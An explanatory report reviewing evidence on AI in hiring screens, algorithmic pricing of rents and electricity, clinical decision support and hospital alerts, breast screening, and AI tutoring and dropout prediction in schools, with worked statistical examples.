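Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the experimenters designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and even employers who decide independently may all reject someone who is poorly qualified. The data show that rejections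 were correlated, but some of those rejections may have been correct, because the data do not show who would have done well in the job.

When researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so no one was rejected by every model, the outcome critics fear most. But applicants would have needed to try about 25 positions to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Employers that buy from different vendors may still reject the same people if the vendors' products share an underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses evidence that models with the same components are more likely to give correlated outputs.

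### Pricing software and whole markets

Pricing software can affect customers of firms that do not use it. If one seller's software raises prices, its rivals can raise theirs too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study finding that prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology. Evaluators therefore need to compare whole markets as well as individual firms.

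In simulations, pricing algorithms that learn only from their own past profits often settle on prices above the competitive level, without instructions to collude. Most of these simulations involve just two firms using the same algorithm, and collusion is harder to sustain with more firms.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted it, but did not rise when only one did. Prices also did not change where a station had no local competitor. If the software had been better at setting prices, those stations should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation for the higher margins.

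Rental housing shows why a higher price alone does not prove coordination. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with pricing software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery, they charged more. This suggests that the software responded faster to demand, which can benefit tenants in a downturn.

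Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination by estimating how tenants respond to rents, then checking whether landlords' prices better fitted maximising profits separately or jointly. Joint maximisation fitted better among landlords using the same software, but they found no significant evidence of it between users of different software. They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent in about 4.2 million homes, which comes to roughly $1.3 billion a year, although they report about $1.5 billion.

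The US government's estimate was much higher. Pricing algorithms added $70 a month to rents in buildings that used them and cost tenants over $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, an article by the American housing organisation NLIHC. The estimate comes from the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which isolates the effect of coordination, so it doesn't measure the software's overall effect on rents either. An article published by PYMNTS gives a reason to expect a smaller figure. When buildings are nearly full, a landlord has few empty flats for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so there is less competition for coordination to remove.

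It is also unclear how the coordination arises. Landlords who share data through the same software may set higher rents without colluding, because they know more about demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to distinguish information sharing from collusion.

The most direct recent measurement comes from batteries that sell electricity in Australia. Their owners use software that submits bids automatically, and competing owners often use the same supplier. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, recalculated the market's results with one battery's bid changed, to see whether it had passed up a profitable sale. He then estimated how much weight, λ, the bids gave to the profits of rival-owned batteries with the same software:

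implied objective = battery owner's profit + λ × profit of rivals with the same software

λ is the weight that a battery's bidding objective places on rivals' profits. If λ is 0, only the owner's profit counts. Suppose a sale would earn the owner $100 but cost those rivals $150 by lowering the market price. Forgoing the sale fits this objective only if λ is at least 0.67. Eschenbaum estimated that λ was close to 1 during the evening peak. He repeated the test with 500 comparable groups of batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well.

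The effect appeared only when one supplier's software controlled more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Below that share, the test could have detected coordination but found none. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids would have stayed the same. A competition authority that looked only at who owned the batteries would have counted them as independent competitors.

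## Do patients do better when clinics and hospitals use AI?

Some patients probably do better, but few studies have tracked patients' health. Better clinical decisions have not reliably led to measurably better health. In two large studies in Kenya, an assistant called AI Consult improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but neither study found a significant change in patients' outcomes. The evidence of benefit is stronger for some hospital alerts and for breast screening. All these tools advise professionals, unlike the chatbots that members of the public consulted in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

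### A second reader for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often without a specialist to ask. A tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinicians' electronic notes. Each time a clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool sends the notes so far to the model. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change the decision.

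*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results for March and April, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

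| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool (95 percent confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10% (1% to 19%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error every 13.9 visits means 7.2 fewer errors per 100 visits. Since that was a 12.7 percent relative reduction, the reviewers must have found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it.

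The study's main weakness is that the reviewers judged notes rather than patients. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the errors it appeared to prevent may therefore have been gaps in the notes rather than in the care. This is most likely for history-taking, which showed the largest improvement. Pairs of reviewers also agreed on whether a visit contained an error only slightly more often than expected by chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

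Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those seen by clinicians with the tool, 3.8 percent did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 39 percent of patients answered. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who, in a reviewer's judgement, had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not (7.9 against 12.3 percent), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

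### The same tool in a trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues began recruiting patients four days after the first study ended. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. The staff who phoned patients and the doctors who classified the outcomes did not know which clinicians had the tool.

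Clinicians with AI Consult again wrote better notes, with 74 percent higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71 percent higher odds for their treatment plan. But treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) compared with 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent interval 0.55 to 1.08).

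News reports could therefore give very different impressions of the same trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw failure rates of 2.2 and 2.0 percent, while NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in failures. Both noted that the difference was not statistically significant.

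Raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth in both clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
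| Both clinics together | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The combined figures make the tool look harmful because most of the patients treated with it attended the clinic where more treatments fail with or without the tool. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians without balancing the groups within each clinic, and the split was very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of 1,489 patients saw a clinician with the tool, compared with 90 of 675 at Pipeline. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely cause. The adjusted figure, which they used for their main analysis, is the better guide. The paper also reports that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker support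 than it seems.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Clinicians evidently should have followed more of the advice.

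Hostility to the tool is an unlikely explanation. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 42 Penda staff on an earlier version of the tool. According to Agweyu and colleagues, clinicians in that study saw the tool as an aid that improved their reasoning and left them in charge.

Coaching may matter more. In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could have been chance. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Managers then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach the others, and showed everyone how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20 percent, but stayed at 40 percent among clinicians who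 couldn't see the alerts. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may have tested a weaker version of the programme.

Penda's safety reports from the first study include two deaths, and the software had generated red alerts for both patients. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without access to the software. The other, in the group with access, was an infant with low blood oxygen, seen early in the rollout when alerts did not always appear on screen. Penda's reviewers judged that following the alerts might have prevented either death.

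### Room for a modest benefit

The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. It therefore did not show that the tool helps, but the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely. The odds ratio reasonably supports this, since its interval stops just short of halving the odds. But the conclusion is too strong for the interval for the absolute difference, because preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients would be a very large effect when the starting rate is about 20.

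Fewer errors can easily translate into a small change in outcomes. Suppose a treatment error doubles the risk of failure. If 57 percent of visits contain an error and 2.0 percent of treatments fail, the risk must be about 1.27 percent without an error and 2.55 percent with one. Reducing errors to 49 percent of visits would then give:

0.51 × 1.27% + 0.49 × 2.55% ≈ 1.9%

The difference is one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. Detecting it would take about 300,000 patients in each group, even if every patient had a different clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His colleague Alastair Denniston pointed out in the University of Birmingham announcement that many primary care patients have minor illnesses that pass whatever the clinician does.

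The trial may also have understated the benefit. Some clinicians in the group without AI Consult had probably used it until a few days earlier, unless the trial kept the same groups as the first study. In that study, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they learned to avoid common mistakes. If those who moved to the comparison group kept these habits, their patients benefited too. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could exchange advice.

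Fourteen days was also too short for the trial to detect most benefits that take months to appear. A clinical officer told NPR that a yellow alert prompted her to listen to the heart of a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. She heard a sign of a congenital defect that a specialist later confirmed. Missing it might have done no visible harm for months. This single case doesn't show how often alerts lead to such a diagnosis.

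A clinic might want the tool to save money, even without proof that it improves health. The model cost four US cents per patient, and clinics using it spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. However, Agweyu and colleagues chose this comparison after the trial, and the four cents exclude the cost of installing and running the software. Both studies also took place in a private urban network with unusually good digital records. Korom and colleagues report that Penda had already used an older rule-based system to raise adherence to guidelines from about 40 percent, the national level, to over 90 percent. A less organised clinic might gain more from AI Consult, or might fail to get clinicians to use it.

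### Alerts for patients already in danger

Deaths are much easier to study among seriously ill patients. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026). When Epic's deterioration index put a patient in the highest-risk category, the system automatically alerted a rapid response team made up of critical care staff.

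The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1 percent before the alerts to 18.6 percent afterwards. The odds of death fell by 24 percent, or by 18 percent after adjustment for recorded differences between patients, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill. They may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Response teams attended 37.5 percent of high-risk stays after the change, up from 25.3 percent. For every 100 such stays, that is about 12 more with a team visit, and there were 4.5 fewer deaths. If the extra visits alone caused the improvement, more than one in three saved a life, which is hard to believe. Some of the improvement may have come from teams reaching other patients sooner. But the hospitals also trained their staff and added alerts to the electronic record as part of the same programme, and the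 researchers credit the combination. The results are encouraging for the programme as a whole but give little evidence of how much the model contributed.

Gallo and colleagues had studied the same index at Stanford with a stronger design. They found fewer escalations but could not tell whether deaths changed. Their measure of escalation counted a call to the emergency team as a bad outcome, but the New Jersey programme was meant to prompt more of these calls. A hospital using this measure could therefore conclude that the New Jersey programme had made care worse.

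The best evidence on deaths comes from a trial of CONCERN, the system that predicts deterioration from nurses' record-keeping. The trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the algorithm, 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the units with the algorithm also went home sooner. Some of the raw difference could be due to an uneven split, as in Kenya, because there were only 74 units and units differ greatly in how ill their patients are. Still, randomisation makes this result much more persuasive than a comparison of two periods.

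### More cancers found, fewer readings

A breast screening trial would have to follow women for many years to find out whether fewer die, so the Swedish MASAI trial used an intermediate measure, the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between one screening and the next. Many of these are aggressive or were missed at an earlier screening.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest scores. These radiologists could see the areas the software had marked as suspicious. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results for interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

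| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI. This is strong evidence that a screening programme can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers. The evidence for better health is weaker, because the rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher.

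The software helped to find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused illness, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Later screening rounds will help to show how many cancers were of each kind. The trial tested a single product in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists, so results may differ in other programmes.

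### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

A tool can also fail to help because staff stop using it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in a large hospital's emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results for 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and doctors' use of the tool fell from 68 to 30 percent of cases over the study.

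Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28 percent. If a doctor had a 60 percent chance of using it in the first hour, for example, the chance four hours later would be:

odds = (0.60 ÷ 0.40) × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40, or a chance of about 29 percent

Novelty wearing off is a more likely reason than fatigue for the fall in use over four weeks, because shifts do not get longer from one week to the next. Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue, but even within a shift, doctors might use the tool less because the department is busier or because they already know their patients. Doctors were more likely to use it when they consulted radiology, so they may have been saving it for cases where it seemed worth the time.

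The study was a small early evaluation, and Yesil does not describe the units as randomised. It could not show whether the tool would have helped patients if doctors had kept using it. The study found no adverse events, but even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the tool, the true rate could have been as high as one in 380.

Penda had a similar problem with the first version of AI Consult. Clinicians had to open it themselves, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda solved this by running the checks automatically, but clinicians don't always act on the advice they see, as happened with the red alerts.

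### Does AI weaken doctors' own skills?

Heavy use of AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software was introduced and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The difference was statistically significant, and all the doctors were experienced.

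Losing the habit of searching carefully is a plausible explanation, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the period before the software arrived and 1,382, with and without AI, in an equally long period afterwards, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Detection with the software was 25.3 percent, which is also lower than before it arrived. If loss of skill were the only change, the software would have made up for only half of it. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without the software.

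The finding therefore justifies a better study more than a change in practice. Centres could randomly assign some doctors to work without AI for a few weeks at a time and compare them with doctors who had never used it. This would measure the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi describe. AI Consult needs the same test. Its users triggered fewer red alerts on the first attempt, but they knew the software was monitoring their work, so this does not show how they would work without it.

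When a tool gives advice might also affect how well clinicians keep their skills. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician makes the first attempt. Colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it. The first approach might protect skill better, but that is a guess because nobody has compared the two directly.

### Which devices need a trial with patients?

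The tools in these studies have better evidence than most. Lunde and co-authors found that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 US-authorised AI devices on patient-centred outcomes. For 28 of the 34 devices linked to registered trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and for three it was a process measure. Twenty-five of the trials had 500 participants or fewer. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 devices but only three of the trials.

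The count of three probably misses some studies. Lunde and co-authors looked for trial registrations in the summaries that regulators publish when they authorise a device, so a hospital's later trial would often not appear there. They also searched for publications automatically, by device and manufacturer name. But the missed studies are unlikely to change the conclusion that outcome evidence is rare. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, an earlier review of 691 devices authorised by 2023, similarly found that only six reported a randomised trial.

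Most devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, which may never have had a trial. Lunde and co-authors propose three stages of evidence instead: tests on varied past data before authorisation, a study of at least 500 people during normal clinical work around the time of authorisation, and afterwards a trial of at least 2,000 people that measures patient outcomes.

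Requiring a trial of patient outcomes for every device would be wasteful. Software that measures the volume of the heart from a scan, for instance, mainly has to agree with careful manual measurement. If doctors would make the same decisions with either number, patients' outcomes should be the same. A trial is also less necessary when earlier trials have shown that the change a device produces, such as faster stroke treatment, improves outcomes.

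The case for a trial is strongest when a device changes who gets treated or replaces a human check. Deterioration alerts change who gets treated, and AI-supported breast screening does both. In both cases, accuracy alone cannot show whether the extra treatment helps or what staff will neglect while they respond. Devices that find more disease need especially careful evaluation, because a higher detection rate can mean either lives saved or unnecessary treatment.

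The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is, so a fixed minimum of 2,000 makes little sense. Among the high-risk patients in New Jersey, about 2,500 would be enough to detect a fall in deaths from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, if hospitals could randomise patients individually. In Penda's clinics, a trial of 2,000 patients would detect a benefit only if the tool cut treatment failures from 2.0 percent to about 0.6 percent. Regulators could reasonably demand outcome trials first for tools used with very ill patients, where trials are affordable and mistakes are most dangerous. For primary care tools, a health service could randomise the order in which hundreds of clinics get the software and use routine records to count hospital admissions and deaths.

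A rule that applied only to authorised devices would still miss some AI tools. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so Penda, its partners and a charitable funder ran the trial there by choice.

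## Do pupils learn more when schools use AI?

Some pupils learn more when schools use AI, but many learn no more than they would have without it, and in a few studies they learned less. The results depend heavily on whether researchers test pupils with the AI or without it. Algebra that a pupil completes with a chatbot shows what the two can do together, not what the pupil has learned. This matters more in schools than in clinics, because a correct diagnosis helps the patient whoever made it, but a correct homework answer is worth little unless the pupil learned something by finding it. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a 2026 OECD report that found that pupils often do better work with AI, but that the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to it.

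### More practice problems solved, lower exam scores

A trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 showed that unrestricted AI can harm pupils' learning (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025). Nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classrooms attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with ordinary GPT-4, with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

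The percentages below come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gives the exam results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice problems solved correctly | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower (−0.19 SD) |
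| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same (−0.01 SD) |

Both chatbots improved practice results, so a school that looked only at those would have adopted either one. But ordinary GPT-4 moderately lowered exam scores, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. The tutor version neither lowered nor raised exam scores, although pupils solved more than twice as many practice problems with it.

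The tutor version could have done better because it withheld answers or because it used guidance from teachers, as Walker, Fesler and colleagues point out in a Stanford review published in November 2026. They also describe a trial with 199 American college students in which those who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got hints. Telling a chatbot to give hints therefore does not guarantee better learning. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but this may not help pupils who copy the answers.

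There are signs of the same problem outside experiments. FutureEd, an American think tank, reported on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 by Rismanchian and colleagues. They analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform for pupils from grade 5 to college. Students can easily paste some of its problems into a chatbot, but problems with graphs are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems. On supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 25 percent for text problems relative to graph problems. For a student who would otherwise have had an 80 percent chance of answering correctly, this means:

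odds = (0.80 ÷ 0.20) × 0.75 = 3, or a chance of 75 percent

This difference-in-differences estimate depends on parallel trends, and the records don't show who used a chatbot. But unlike a four-session trial, the study covers years of ordinary schoolwork.

### Advice for the tutor instead of the pupil

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests replies to human tutors who teach by text chat. Tutors can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and pupils can't copy from the AI because only the tutor sees it. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested the tool for seven weeks with 783 tutors and 1,013 American pupils in grades 3 to 6 who were behind in maths. They randomised which tutors had access to the tool and measured how often pupils passed a short test at the end of a session.

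| Tutors | Pass rate without the tool | Pass rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, while Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher for a coaching programme. The average gain of 4 points includes sessions in which tutors didn't open the tool. The estimated gain in sessions where they did was 14 points, which implies that they used it in about 29 percent of sessions (4 ÷ 14).

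It is less certain that pupils retained what they learned. Wang and colleagues originally planned to use end-of-year maths scores as their main outcome, but these did not improve significantly. They switched to the session tests because pupils kept moving between tutors with and without the tool, which left little contrast between groups of pupils. The reason is a good one, but a session test is only a proxy for lasting learning. They roughly estimate that a full year with the tool might raise end-of-year scores by 0.024 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 51st percentile. Even a gain that small could be worth $20 per tutor.

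### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), pupils used the AI themselves and their test scores rose. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, spent half their maths lessons for eight weeks using Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

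On a test that an outside firm wrote and ran, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). This would take a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained more, with the effect rising by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation in their starting score:

one SD below average: 0.258 − 0.195 ≈ 0.06 SD

one SD above average: 0.258 + 0.195 ≈ 0.45 SD

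The lessons therefore probably widened the gap between strong and weak pupils. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that this is the opposite of what they want. They also equate the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. That figure is large mainly because pupils there usually progress slowly, and the lower end of the interval would amount to about two months.

Google helped run the trial of its own product, although the outside test reduces the risk of bias. The final sample with complete data had 1,423 pupils, but the AEA RCT Registry entry reports that losses were unrelated to which group a pupil was in. A more important limit is that the other classes continued with standard lessons, so the result reflects the combined effect of Gemini, devices, pair work and new lesson plans. A third group with the same lesson structure but a textbook instead of Gemini would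 have shown how much Gemini added.

Walker and colleagues describe a larger American trial, in which Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor with 6,997 pupils who were already using an online maths platform. Pupils with the AI tutor practised more slowly, completed fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. They improved on one practised item, but only when the platform made them answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. An AI tutor may add more where qualified teachers are scarce, as in Sierra Leone, than where pupils already have a good maths programme, but the trials differed in too many ways to establish this.

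### What the 52 causal studies show

Walker and colleagues searched a Stanford collection of 1,686 papers and identified 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or used similar designs, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. A language model did much of the first screening, so the review may have missed some good studies.

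The review's main finding is that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use consistently improves learning. This fits the Turkish and ALEKS results, but it is hard to test because students can use the same chatbot for both and choose how to use it. In one trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who mostly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mostly had the AI draft essays, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

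Students' opinions are a poor guide to what they have learned. In a trial with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England, those who studied a text with only a chatbot understood and remembered less than those who took notes. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. Most of the newly added studies took place in universities, so schools often have to rely on evidence about older students.

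Teachers can save time with AI, but that doesn't necessarily benefit their pupils. In an English trial with 259 science teachers, ChatGPT cut lesson preparation by 25 minutes a week, or 31 percent, with no loss in the quality of the lesson plans. The trial did not measure what pupils learned. Sungu and colleagues (2026) measured this in Turkey, where 193 teachers either received a GPT-4o assistant for a semester or worked as usual. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Pupils of teachers with the assistant also became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI.

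Tutor CoPilot helped weaker tutors most. This may be because its users received short suggestions for a specific mistake, while the Turkish teachers mostly generated whole teaching materials and hardly revised them. A weak teacher may be less able to spot what is wrong with a worksheet. Neither trial tested this explanation, but a school could look for the problem by checking how often its teachers revise AI-made quizzes.

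### Predicting who will drop out

Some school AI systems predict pupils' results instead of teaching. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school characteristics. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) covered about 215,000 pupils and found that the system ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high-risk.

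In Wisconsin, pupils labelled high risk were supposed to get extra help. In a regression discontinuity analysis, Perdomo and colleagues estimated that changing a pupil's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or a large benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores, which is one reason to doubt a large effect. The state also kept no systematic record of the help pupils received, so nobody can tell whether pupils got help that didn't work or got no extra help at all.

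The ranking also tended to place white pupils below other pupils who were equally likely to graduate. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 percent, the predicted chance of graduating was about 35 percent for white pupils and about 60 percent for others. A school that worked through the list from the lowest score would have helped the white pupils first.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts, and used each to select the 11 percent of pupils with the highest predicted risk. Of the pupils selected with the full model, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of those selected with the school-level model. The figures are close because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income that a pupil's school and district predict most of the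 risk. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 percent of its dropouts.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that help would raise the graduation rate equally with either list. This assumes that it adds the same number of percentage points to every pupil's chance of graduating, unless the pupil was already almost certain to graduate. In a year group of 65,000, each list contains about 7,150 pupils, so a gain of 5 points would produce about 360 extra graduates either way. But suppose the help instead rescued one in eight of those who would not have graduated:

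individual list: 7,150 × 0.39 ÷ 8 ≈ 350 extra graduates

school-level list: 7,150 × 0.32 ÷ 8 ≈ 290 extra graduates

Individual scores would then have some value, and staff can also use them to find struggling pupils in good schools. Still, the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about whether the support works. Wisconsin could have learned more by testing different kinds of support in its five worst-affected schools than by improving the predictions.

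### What the September 2026 bans could reveal

A review by Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether learning gains from AI last. Some American studies retested students after three days to a week. A Brazilian study tested undergraduates after 45 days and found that those who had used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation remembered less than those who had not used it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British trial in which human tutors checked the AI's messages, also leaves longer-term learning to future research. None of the review's 12 studies of tools for educators appears to have tested whether teachers become worse at planning or explaining without AI.

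School bans might provide some of this evidence. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI for a year. New York City's ban covers about 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade, with exceptions for assistive technology (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). Los Angeles, which has about 378,000 pupils (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*), blocked the tools on school laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*).

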